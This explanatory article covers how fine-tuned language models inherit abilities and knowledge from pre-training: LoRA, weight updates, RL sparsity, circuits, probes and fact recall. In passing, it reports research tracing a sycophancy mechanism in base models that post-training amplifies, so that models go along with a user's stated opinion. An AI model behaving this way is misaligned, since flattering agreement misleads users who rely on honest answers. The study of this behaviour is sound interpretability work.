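# What Fine-Tuned Models Inherit from Pre-Training, and How It Affects Explanations of Their Decisions

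## Pre-training, fine-tuning and the kinds of explanation

Most AI models in use today go through two rounds of training. In pre-training, a developer trains a neural network on a very large, general body of data, such as text from the web. This produces the pre-trained model, or base model. In fine-tuning, the same developer or someone else trains the base model further on a much smaller body of data suited to a particular purpose, producing a fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model inherits a great deal from its base model. This makes its decisions harder to explain, because many explanation methods examine only the input, the fine-tuning data or the finished network.

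Pre-training is far larger than fine-tuning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute pre-trained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then trained them on another 150 to 200 billion tokens of more selective text. For the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, these two stages took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors. All the later training took about nine days, including the repeated runs needed to find good settings.

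### Ways to fine-tune a model

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Full fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and lets all of them change. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) represents this as a change from Φ₀ to Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ has as many entries as Φ₀. For the language model GPT-3, that is 175 billion numbers for every new task.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the cheaper method that Hu and colleagues proposed. It freezes the base weights and trains a small correction beside them. Where the base model multiplies an input x by a weight matrix W₀, the adapted model computes

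h = W₀x + BAx

B and A are thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W₀. B starts at zero, so the adapted model is identical to the base model when training begins. On SST-2, a standard test of sentiment in film reviews, the language model RoBERTa reached 95.1% accuracy with 0.3 million parameters trained this way, compared with 94.8% when all 125 million were fine-tuned. The finished model keeps W₀ unchanged and uses it in every prediction.

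*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning on the small and medium-sized datasets common in post-training, but falls behind once the dataset exceeds what its small matrices can hold.

A developer can also replace only the last layer of the pre-trained network and leave the rest unchanged. A language model's last layer produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, but a sentiment classifier needs only two outputs, positive and negative, so the developer substitutes a small new layer. The pre-trained network is then called the backbone and the new layer the head. Jiang, Cheng and Li (2024), in *Why pre-training is beneficial for downstream classification tasks?*, write such a classifier as Wᵀf(x) + b, where f(x) is the backbone's representation of the input and training sets only W and b. The classifier then inherits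 everything it extracts from the text, and fine-tuning determines only how to weigh it. Many classifiers combine a new head with full fine-tuning of the backbone, which makes it harder to separate what the classifier inherits from what it learns in fine-tuning. When Jiang and colleagues compared the two set-ups, on image models and on language models fine-tuned for SST-2, full fine-tuning discarded a considerable part of the word and image-patch combinations that the frozen backbone had supplied.

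Chat assistants need no new head, since their output is still text. Their second round of training, called post-training, usually has several steps. In instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning), the model learns to imitate example dialogues. In preference optimization, it learns to favour the better of two candidate answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and receives a reward, for instance when the solution to a mathematics problem is correct. The reward provides very little information. Thinking Machines considered a training run with about 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, for right or wrong, the whole run supplies 320,000 bits, about a tenth of the number of parameters in the smallest possible LoRA correction for a model of 8 billion parameters. This limits how much the model can learn from the reward, but its behaviour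 can still shift a long way, because a few bits are enough to choose between behaviours that the base model already has.

### Inside the network

Nearly all of these language models are transformers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains how they work. The model splits its input into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer it computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, for every position in the text. These states, called activations, change with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. The state at a position can include information from earlier positions, and a chat model generates its answer from the state at the last position after the final layer.

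Each layer adds to the state that it receives and does not start afresh. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this, leaving out a rescaling step, as

h_ℓ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

The term h₀ is the embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token before the model adds any context. Attn is the output of a layer's attention heads, which mainly move information between positions and are unrelated to the classification head above. MLP is the output of a block that processes each position separately and often supplies facts and transforms features. The running total of these terms is the residual stream. Because it is a sum, researchers can isolate what a single component contributed. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one task.

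### One word, three explanations

Suppose a company adds a new head to a base model and fine-tunes the whole model on 2,000 film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. None of the reviews contains the word "lacklustre". The company then wants to know why the classifier gives the text "A lacklustre sequel" a 0.93 probability of being negative.

There are at least three ways to explain a model's decision. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) sort explanation methods by whether they attribute the output to parts of the input, training examples, or the model's internal components. They point out that all three kinds use much the same techniques, which either change or remove an item and record what happens to the output, or estimate the effect using calculus.

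Input attribution gives each word in the input a score. If the company masks "lacklustre" and the probability drops from 0.93 to 0.55, the word gets a score of 0.38 and is highlighted in the display. The word did matter, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines the task only as splitting a single prediction into contributions from each feature. It cautions that most such methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these can be read as causal only under further assumptions. The finished model also stays fixed, so the score cannot show whether the model learned the word's meaning in pre-training or in fine-tuning.

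Training data attribution scores each training example by its effect on a prediction. The exact version removes one review from the 2,000, fine-tunes again and compares the predictions, while influence functions and similar methods estimate the effect without retraining. The company gets back a few loosely similar reviews, perhaps one that calls another film "dull" and one that complains about a tired sequel. These reviews probably helped, because without examples like them the head would not have learned which output goes with disapproval. But they cannot have taught the model the word. The method searched only the 2,000 reviews, so it could not have listed a pre-training document, however much that document mattered.

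Component attribution scores attention heads, MLP blocks or other internal parts. The company might find that, at "lacklustre", a block in the middle layers adds something to the residual stream that later layers treat as negative. This locates the knowledge in the network, but finding out whether it came from pre-training or fine-tuning requires looking at the base model too. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) makes this comparison for a mechanism that leads instruction-tuned models to go along with a user's stated opinion. The mechanism was already present in the base model, and post-training amplified it. The ten strongest of the early attention heads involved had an average effect of 0.051 in the base model and 0.116 after post-training.

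The explanation for "lacklustre" is probably similar. In the pre-training text, the word appears in complaints about performances, meals and quarterly results, much as "dull" does, so the base model learns to represent the two words similarly. Fine-tuning on reviews with "dull" then links the negative label to whatever the two representations have in common. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) give this some support in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. They studied base models that had not been tuned for sentiment and found a single direction in the activations that runs from negative to positive. A direction fitted on 30 positive and 30 negative English adjectives also gave sensible readings on the opening of *Harry Potter* in French. Removing the sentiment direction cut one model's above-chance accuracy on sentences from film reviews by 76%. Base models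 therefore represent sentiment in a form that a classifier could reuse, but these results don't show whether this classifier did so for "lacklustre".

### Available, used, and due to pre-training

"The model inherited it" can mean three different things, and evidence for one often passes for evidence of another.

Information is *available* if someone can read it from the model's activations, even if the model does nothing with it. Researchers usually read it with a probe, a small classifier they train on the activations. Information is *used* if removing it from the activations changes the model's output. An output has a *pre-training origin* if different pre-training would have changed it.

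A model can represent a property without using it. The classifier's activations may well encode the fact that "lacklustre" is the British spelling. A probe could detect this, and the company could delete it without changing the prediction at all. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) states that being extractable is necessary but not sufficient for a property to be used. Models can fail to use information even when it is exactly what the task requires. Laubrock tested models on whether statements with and without negation were true. Probes recovered the truth at or near the best possible score in every model, but several base models' own answers did not reflect it until post-training corrected them. In that case, post-training seems to have mostly changed how the model turns what it represents into an answer.

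The same caution applies to sentiment. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) reports probes that classify SST-2 sentences from emotion-related features with 79% to 82% accuracy, but notes that this shows only that a classifier can recover the information. Showing that the model uses the information requires an intervention. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes an early method, which removes a property from the activations and measures how the model's behaviour changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also recommends intervening, after reviewing cases from neuroscience and AI in which researchers could decode a property that played no part in the behaviour.

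The fact that a model uses some piece of knowledge also doesn't show that the knowledge came from pre-training. Suppose "dull" occurs in 300 of the 2,000 reviews. The classifier surely uses the fact that "dull" is negative, but it could have learned this from the reviews alone. Task data can teach a model a lot. *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* (2022) found that models pre-trained on only the task's own dataset often perform about as well as models given standard pre-training on a huge corpus, or better.

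The reviews never contain "lacklustre", but that doesn't prove that the classifier's prediction for it comes from pre-training alone. A fine-tuned model normally keeps its base model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens (Câmara, 2026, *Inherited Weights*). If that tokenizer cuts the word into "lack" and "lustre", the classifier may have learned from reviews complaining that a film "lacks tension" that "lack" is negative. The clean test would be to pre-train again on the same corpus without the sentences that contain "lacklustre", repeat the fine-tuning exactly, and check whether the prediction stays at 0.93. If it does, those sentences were not needed for the prediction.

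The choice of comparison matters because a classifier with no pre-training will differ from this one in almost every output, for reasons that may have little to do with what any word means. *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?* (2021) describes models that were pre-trained on strings of random nonsense words and still got much of the usual benefit. The paper suggests that this is because pre-training leaves the weights at a better starting point.

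In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained small language models in two stages. Between the stages, they replaced everything tied to a vocabulary, namely the tokenizer, the embeddings and the output layer. After 10 million words of English in the second stage, models that had started on German or Turkish were 35% and 37% ahead of models without a first stage on a standard measure of prediction error, and those that had started on English were 45% ahead. Most of the early lead came from a circuit that continues repeated sequences whatever the words mean. When the researchers built such a circuit by hand in an otherwise random network, it matched the full gain at 30 million words. In a longer run, the lead from English shrank to about 4% by 100 million words. Pre-training changed the outputs in these experiments, but knowledge of particular words accounted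 for little of the change.

### What each inquiry requires

How far the company can get with "lacklustre" depends on what it has access to.

| Question | What an answer requires |
|---|---|
| Which words of the input mattered? | The final model; for some methods its outputs are enough |
| Which fine-tuning examples mattered? | The final model and the fine-tuning data; retraining for an exact answer |
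| Is the information available, and does the model use it? | The final model's weights and activations |
| Was the information there before fine-tuning? | The base model as well |
| Which pre-training documents mattered? | Both models and the pre-training data |
| Would different pre-training have changed the output? | The ability to retrain, or a set of base models to compare |

Developers often withhold what the lower rows require, and many release only the final weights. Ettinger and colleagues mention that Qwen 3 32B, a strong open model of the same size as theirs, has no public base model. That rules out methods such as *TuCo* (2025), which needs the pre-trained model to measure how much fine-tuning contributes to a single response. In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that explaining a fine-tuned model means tracing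 its predictions to the pre-training data, because most of its knowledge comes from there. Their method requires the pre-trained and fine-tuned weights, as well as the pre-training corpus.

Retraining is the hardest requirement to meet. Fittschen and colleagues could repeat both stages many times because their models had 127 million parameters and a run on 100 million words took about 40 minutes on one processor. At the scale of Olmo 3's larger model, a single complete run would cost about $2.75 million at rental prices. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) call repeated pre-training on different corpora unrealistic and instead fine-tune each of two base models on each of two instruction datasets. If a behaviour follows the base model whichever dataset is used, it probably comes from pre-training. This method is cheaper than repeating pre-training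 but less precise. Their two main base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, differ in size and architecture as well as pre-training data, so the design can trace a behaviour to the base model but can't show which part of the pre-training text was responsible.

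## How pre-trained knowledge survives in weights and circuits

Fine-tuning usually leaves a model close to its base model, mainly because of how developers do it. In the simplest kind of training, each step moves the weights against the gradient g, the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. A small number η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. After T steps the weights have changed by

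ΔW = −η (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)

The learning rate, the number of steps and the gradients all tend to be small in fine-tuning. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk et al., 2023) puts the learning rate at one to three orders of magnitude below the pre-training average. A company that trains on 2,000 film reviews three times, in batches of 32, takes fewer than 200 steps. If the base model already represents what the task needs, the gradients soon shrink because little error remains to correct.

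The change needed for fine-tuning can also be simple. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) cites a 2021 result by Aghajanyan and colleagues that fine-tuning still works when the weights can move only within a small, randomly chosen subspace of all possible changes. LoRA builds on this idea. But the result shows only that a small subspace is enough, and ordinary fine-tuning can use more.

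### The size and shape of the change

Altaf compared seven pairs of released base and instruction-tuned models and found that their weights differed by 1% to 13% of the size of the base weights. In OLMo 2 1B, whose developers published each stage, instruction tuning changed the weights by 9.8%, while preference optimization and reinforcement learning each changed them by less than half a percent. The specialised mathematics and coding versions of Qwen2.5 were trained on far more data, and the difference between their weights and those of their base models is about as large as the base weights themselves.

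A base model's abilities survive post-training because training moves the weights in directions that mostly leave those abilities alone, not simply because the weights change little. Altaf added random noise to the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, matching the size of its real post-training update in each weight matrix. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. The real update, by contrast, produced a working assistant that scored 64.5%.

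Researchers describe these directions with the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term detects one pattern v in the input and writes one pattern u to the output, with strength σ. The rank of an update is the number of terms it needs. Some papers report that fine-tuning updates have nearly full rank, which suggests a diffuse change, and others that they are concentrated in a few directions. Altaf found that both are true of the same matrices. In an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, the update had a few strong directions and a very long tail of weak ones. The strongest term held 4.2% of the update's energy (the sum of the squared strengths), compared with 0.6% for pure noise, but 97% of the terms were at least a hundredth as strong as the strongest one, compared with 99.6% for noise.

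This shape is a poor indicator of what the model learned. Instruction data, Wikipedia articles and Python code all gave similar shapes on the Qwen model, and text with shuffled words gave the most concentrated update. Altaf also ran preference optimization twice, once with real preference labels and once after swapping half of the labels at random. The first model preferred the better answer in 65% of held-out pairs and the second stayed at chance, yet the two updates had almost the same size and shape.

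Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, tested which parts of an update matter. They took 12 post-training sequences, on models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and wrote each update in terms of the base model's own patterns. An update to a weight matrix can change the strengths σ of existing pairs of input and output patterns, connect existing input patterns to different output patterns, or use patterns outside the base matrix's set. The strengths barely changed. Qi and colleagues then applied each update to the base model without the changes in strength. In 24 of the 25 cases where post-training had clearly helped, the result scored within 4.3 points of the full post-trained model on a set of mathematics benchmarks. They conclude that pre-training builds the structure and post-training mostly reorganises how the model uses it.

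I would not lean on this conclusion too heavily.

In most of these cases, the changes in strength made up about 1% of the update's energy or less, so removing them was bound to do little damage. Only two of the sequences had large enough changes for a fair comparison with removing a random part of the same size, and the results conflicted. In one, removing the changes in strength lowered performance by 4.3 points, compared with 15.2 for the random removal. In the other, a small model trained to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1, removing them lowered performance by 20.3 points, and the model got stuck in long loops of reconsideration without reaching an answer. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, a 2026 paper, reports nearly unchanged strengths in most models, but much larger changes in one group of image models, ConvNeXt networks pre-trained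 on images with captions.

All such comparisons need the right base model, which may not be the published one. Altaf found a cosine similarity of 0.00 between the weights of the main release of the OLMo 2 1B base model and those of the released instruction-tuned model. The actual parent was probably a checkpoint on a separate branch, which had a similarity of 0.995. The difference between the two unrelated models was still shaped like an ordinary fine-tuning update.

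### Updates from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the weights even less than instruction tuning does. When reinforcement learning followed instruction tuning, Qi and colleagues found that its step was between 0.004 and 0.17 times the size of the whole update. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reported that reinforcement learning changes only 5% to 30% of a model's parameters, across seven algorithms and ten models. The changed parameters lie in nearly every weight matrix, and training with different random seeds and datasets changes overlapping sets of parameters.

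Part of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in a format called bf16, which keeps eight significant binary digits, so a weight has to change by roughly 0.2% to 0.4% before its stored value changes. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes updates in which about 99% of the stored weights stay the same, although the high-precision update can change nearly every weight, often by too little to record in bf16.

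*The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that rounding only makes an existing bias in which weights change more visible. *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) summarises the argument in three steps: the training method keeps the new model's outputs close to the old one's, the structure of the pre-trained weights steers the small remaining changes away from those weights' strongest directions, and rounding then hides the smallest changes. In support, *The Path Not Taken* shows that the weights that change overlap with the most important pre-trained weights less often than expected by chance.

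Very small updates can have large effects. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) cites a finding that the strongest single term of a reinforcement learning update, scaled up to the size of the full update, gives a base model virtually the same reasoning ability. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers (26 bytes) on top of a frozen Qwen2.5 model with 8 billion parameters, and the model reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. No method of solving word problems fits in 26 bytes, so nearly everything the model used to solve them must have been in the frozen weights. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to perform as well.

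Reinforcement learning also preserves more of a model's other abilities than supervised training does. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found this difference between models that performed similarly on a new task. The KL divergence between the fine-tuned and base models on that task, a measure of how far the output probabilities have moved, predicted forgetting. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports an R² of 0.96 for this relationship. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes the advantage to reinforcement learning's use of answers that the model has just produced. Supervised training also caused substantially less forgetting when the answers were regenerated at every pass through the data, but generating them only once, at the start, was not enough.

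### Wrappers over intact abilities

Weight measurements can't show what fine-tuning did to a particular ability. Jain and colleagues studied this in toy models whose abilities they controlled. They made some with Tracr, which compiles a short program directly into a transformer's weights, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar, with tasks such as counting how often a letter occurs.

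In the main experiment, a model learned in pre-training to count several letters, in one version almost always the letter *a*. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data they planted a shortcut: each string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could now get the right answer without learning to count *b* at all, by counting *a* and adding one. If f(x) is the old ability, the fine-tuned model computes

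g(f(x)), where g(n) = n + 1

Jain and colleagues call g a wrapper. The model appears to have switched from counting *a* to counting *b*, but it still counts *a* internally.

They tested this by pruning (deleting) neurons. Deleting the wrapper should restore the old ability if fine-tuning had only wrapped it, but no deletion should restore it if fine-tuning had overwritten it. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's accuracy at counting *a*, and its accuracy on the new task fell accordingly. The researchers chose the neurons by their effect on the old task, so the search had some access to the old answers, but choosing so few neurons to delete could hardly teach a network to count.

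The other test was to retrain the model on the old task and see how fast the ability returned. This took between 100 and 1,000 training steps when pre-training had included plenty of examples of the new letter. When pre-training had included very few, it took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had never learned to count the old letter. The phrase "only a few gradient steps" in the paper's summary therefore understates how long revival took in the slower case.

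Whether fine-tuning produces a wrapper also depends on the training conditions. With a higher learning rate and little relevant pre-training, the old count became harder to read from the model's activations. In the compiled models, a higher learning rate without the shortcut changed which letters the model attended to. Fine-tuning can therefore alter an ability itself, especially when it is more aggressive and the model can't easily reuse what it has already learned.

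Jain and colleagues repeated the tests on small language models that write children's stories. They pre-trained the models to include features such as plot twists, then fine-tuned them in several ways to leave twists out. Some of these methods barely worked, and one model still put a twist in 69% of its stories. Another method brought the rate down to 12%, the same as in a model that had never seen twists in pre-training. After 30 steps of retraining on twists, the rate with this method rose to 44% or 56%, depending on the learning rate, compared with 31% for the model that had not been pre-trained on twists. After 300 steps, it was 81% or 69%, compared with 44%. The fine-tuned models relearned twists faster because they had kept much of what they needed to write them.

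### Circuits that stay and circuits that change

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same kind of continuity in a full-sized language model, Llama-7B. The task was entity tracking. The model reads a text about the contents of seven boxes, with statements such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and has to complete "Box F contains the".

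They found the responsible circuit by path patching. They ran the model on the original text and on a version with different objects and labels, then copied activations from the altered run into the original run along a single path between two components. The score for that path is

(p_patched − p_original) / p_original

where p is the probability of the correct answer. A strongly negative score means that the path matters. Starting from the attention heads that directly affect the output, the researchers worked backwards to the heads that feed them. They then dropped the heads that contributed little, which left 72.

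These heads form a chain. Some collect information about the part of the text that mentions the box, others work out the position of the right object, and others pass that position to the end of the text. Only the last group looks up the object itself, using that position.

Prakash and colleagues then tested the same 72 heads in three models fine-tuned from Llama-7B. They replaced the output of each remaining attention head with its average and left the MLP blocks intact. Faithfulness is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

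| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model | 72-head circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored about zero. The result for Vicuna is the least surprising, because fine-tuning hardly changed its performance on this task. The results for the arithmetic models are more informative. Their inherited circuit alone outperforms the whole of Llama-7B, so fine-tuning must have improved how well the old mechanism works. Copying the outputs of the fetching heads from these models into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models, which also means that the models still represent the information in compatible ways. The sycophancy mechanism described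 earlier fits the same pattern, since it is present in the base model and stronger after post-training.

But the old circuit doesn't account for everything. A new search in each of the arithmetic models found 175 heads, which roughly include the original 72. The added heads do the same kinds of work as the old ones.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, reached a different conclusion on tasks the base model does badly. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematics problem. Full fine-tuning raised accuracy from 18.3% to 79.2% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, and from 15.7% to 91.5% on number sequences. At each stage of training, they estimated how much each connection between components affected the output and took the top 5% as the circuit. The components (nodes) stayed largely the same,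 but the connections between them (edges) changed two to three times as much. Most of the edge changes were in the middle layers. LoRA and full fine-tuning gave similar results, as did two larger models.

Part of this gap may come from how changes are counted. A component can have many connections and normally stays in the circuit as long as one of them does, so connections will tend to be added or removed more often than components. The changes in connections still seem to matter. When Wang and colleagues gave extra LoRA capacity to the five layers whose connections had changed most, accuracy on the same addition and subtraction task reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose five layers at random.

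The two findings are compatible if fine-tuning keeps most components and changes how they work together as much as the task requires. Llama-7B could already track entities well above the 14% expected by chance, and its fine-tuning data did not target that skill, so improving the existing circuit was enough. Pythia had no good circuit for most of the arithmetic and needed new connections. The studies also measured different things. Prakash and colleagues tested whether a fixed set of heads still performed the task, which could miss some rewiring among those heads. Finding a component of the pre-trained model in its fine-tuned version is therefore weak evidence that the whole computation is inherited.

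### Facts that remain but go unused

Fine-tuning can also leave knowledge in place but stop the model from using it. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) studied this with questions about facts such as a person's occupation. A model can answer from what it has stored about the person, or take a shortcut and give a common answer of the right type, such as "actor".

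They worked out the mechanism in a transformer with a single layer. There, the strength with which the model stores a fact, which they call its salience, is

S = φ(a)ᵀ W_V φ(s)

Here φ(s) and φ(a) are the embeddings of the subject and the answer, and W_V is the matrix that stores the model's associations. This knowledge reaches the output only if the model's attention to the subject stays above a threshold proportional to 1/S, where S is the fact's salience. Below that threshold, the answer is wrong even though W_V has not changed. Facts that appeared rarely in pre-training have low salience, so they are the first the model fails to recall.

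Fine-tuning can reduce a model's attention to the subject's name in a question. When a training example concerns a little-known fact, the name is of little help in predicting the answer, and the wording of the question ("What is the occupation of…") is often more useful. Training then shifts attention from the name to the wording. Because every question of that type shares the wording, the shift also affects questions about people the model has stored facts about. Training on well-known facts shifts attention toward the name instead.

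To test this in Llama-7B, Ghosal and colleagues built two fine-tuning sets with the same question types and the same three answers: USA, soccer and actor. One set had questions about well-known subjects and the other about obscure ones. They then tested the models only on questions with other answers. The model fine-tuned on well-known subjects got 44.5% right, and the one fine-tuned on obscure subjects got 37.4%. Since neither set contained the test answers, the extra correct answers must have come from pre-training. The second model also attended less to the subject's name, as the theory predicts.

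The effect also appeared on ordinary datasets. On history questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Llama-7B scored 61.4% after fine-tuning on the half of the data it knew best, 55.6% after fine-tuning on the other half, and 58.8% after fine-tuning on all of it. The single-layer proof and the attention patterns make it likely that every fact the weaker model missed was still in its weights. The scores don't prove this, and confirming it for a particular fact requires examining the activations directly.

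This matters for training data attribution. If a fine-tuned model wrongly answers "actor", the fine-tuning examples may have contributed by making it stop using what it had stored about the person, even if none of them contained false information.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Much of the argument turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

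pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time looks incapable on a single attempt, but it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Raising the success rate per attempt to 90% would make the model much more useful in practice without adding a solution that the base model could not already produce.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, reviews the evidence on both sides. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning do much better than their base models on one attempt, but that the base models often catch up given enough attempts. This suggests that training mostly raises the probability of solutions the base model could already produce. Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied the mixture of pre-training data and found that reinforcement learning amplified whichever patterns the mixture had established. Because they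 changed pre-training itself, their experiment gives direct evidence of whether these patterns originate there, unlike comparisons of attempts.

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, similarly holds that post-training in general tends to sharpen skills a model already has, and that missing skills are hard to add late. In Allen-Zhu's earlier experiments, a model pre-trained only on error-free mathematics solutions could not learn to correct errors through a short post-training stage. Full fine-tuning succeeded only when it lasted about as long as pre-training. Allen-Zhu does accept that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand what a model can do.

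The case for new abilities rests partly on controlled tasks. Qu reports that Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught models two functions, f and g, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine them, and the skill transferred to new settings. Bansal and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to unfinished base models and improved their results even when the models had many attempts, which simple sharpening would not do. When supervised fine-tuning came first, they mostly saw sharpening.

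The pass@k evidence is also weaker on problems with few possible answers, because a base model may eventually guess correctly. Success after hundreds of attempts therefore doesn't always mean that the model had a valid method.

Qu argues that the question has no general answer, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on whether the base model ever produces complete solutions and whether it can carry out the individual steps. If it can do both, training amplifies the solutions. If it can do the steps but almost never combines them, training has to teach the combination, and the model may receive no reward to learn from. If it can't do the steps either, it probably needs more supervised training first.

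Qu tested this on small models with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit. The test problems required sequences of two to four operations that included both. Different versions of each model had different supervised training before the same reinforcement learning. The results for Qwen3-1.7B were:

| Supervised training | One attempt, before → after | 64 attempts, before → after |
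|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, G and 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| F, G and 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |

With 100 combined examples, the model improved a great deal even when allowed 64 attempts, which looks like a new ability. With 300, most of the improvement was on the first attempt, which looks like sharpening. The same model and training method can therefore support either interpretation. The model that had learned both operations, but only separately, never produced a full solution, so it never earned a reward.

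Gemma-3-1B was an exception. It also learned F and G separately and solved none of the test problems before reinforcement learning, yet the training raised its success rate on one attempt to 47.6%. Qu later found that the model had already solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Even these rare successes were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to amplify.

The experiments give stronger evidence that occasional complete solutions matter than that separate steps do. Some models learned the operation G only from combined examples. They used it correctly in full solutions but almost always failed when asked to perform it alone. A developer who tested G only on its own would have concluded that these models lacked it.

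## Reading inherited knowledge with probes

A model can fail a direct test of something it has learned, so researchers also look for knowledge in its activations, usually with probes. Probing the model before and after fine-tuning shows whether information that was available in the base model is still available.

### The procedure

Suppose the company with the film-review classifier wants to know whether its model can distinguish praise from complaint in general, and whether the base model already could. It might collect 500 sentences about restaurants, phones and hotels, each labelled approving or disapproving. It then chooses a layer and a position in the text where it will record the activation. In models that process text from left to right, the last token is a common choice because only that position can draw on the whole sentence. The company could also average the activations over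 all positions.

The company runs each sentence through the model without changing any weights and saves the activation h. It then trains the probe, usually a linear classifier:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a list with one weight for each number in h, b is a single number, and σ turns the total into a probability. Training adjusts only w and b. A classification head on a frozen backbone has the same form, but the head makes the model's decision, while a probe has no effect on what the model does.

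The company can also build a probe without training it. It averages the activations of the approving sentences, averages those of the disapproving ones, and uses the difference between the two averages as w. This difference is a direction in activation space, and a sentence's score is its position along it.

Finally, the company tests the probe on sentences it held back. Many studies report the result as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.0.

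### Why a score needs controls

A high score does not show that pre-training taught the model anything. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, probed BERT, an early and widely used language model from Google, for several kinds of grammatical and semantic information. They did the same with BERT's embeddings alone and with a network of the same design whose weights were random. They also probed three fine-tuned versions: one trained on MNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), one on SQuAD (answering questions about a passage) and one on parsing (finding the grammatical links between words). These are some of their F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100:

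| Property | Base BERT | Embeddings only | Random weights | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | 88.5 | 83.9 | 97.4 | 96.0 | 97.3 |
| Type of phrase | 84.4 | 60.2 | 71.5 | 82.2 | 84.4 | 88.7 |
| Semantic role | 92.9 | 79.3 | 77.8 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 92.4 |
| Relation between two things | 79.5 | 58.8 | 39.0 | 78.8 | 79.1 | 77.0 |

A probe on the random network scores 83.9 for parts of speech, even though the network has learned nothing. The network's activations still depend on which word it received, so the probe can learn from its own training data that "table" is usually a noun. Pre-training accounts for only the other 13.6 points. A probe on the embeddings shows how much can be predicted from a word without its context. It does worse than the probe on the random network at identifying types of phrase, presumably because even random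 layers mix in some information about neighbouring words.

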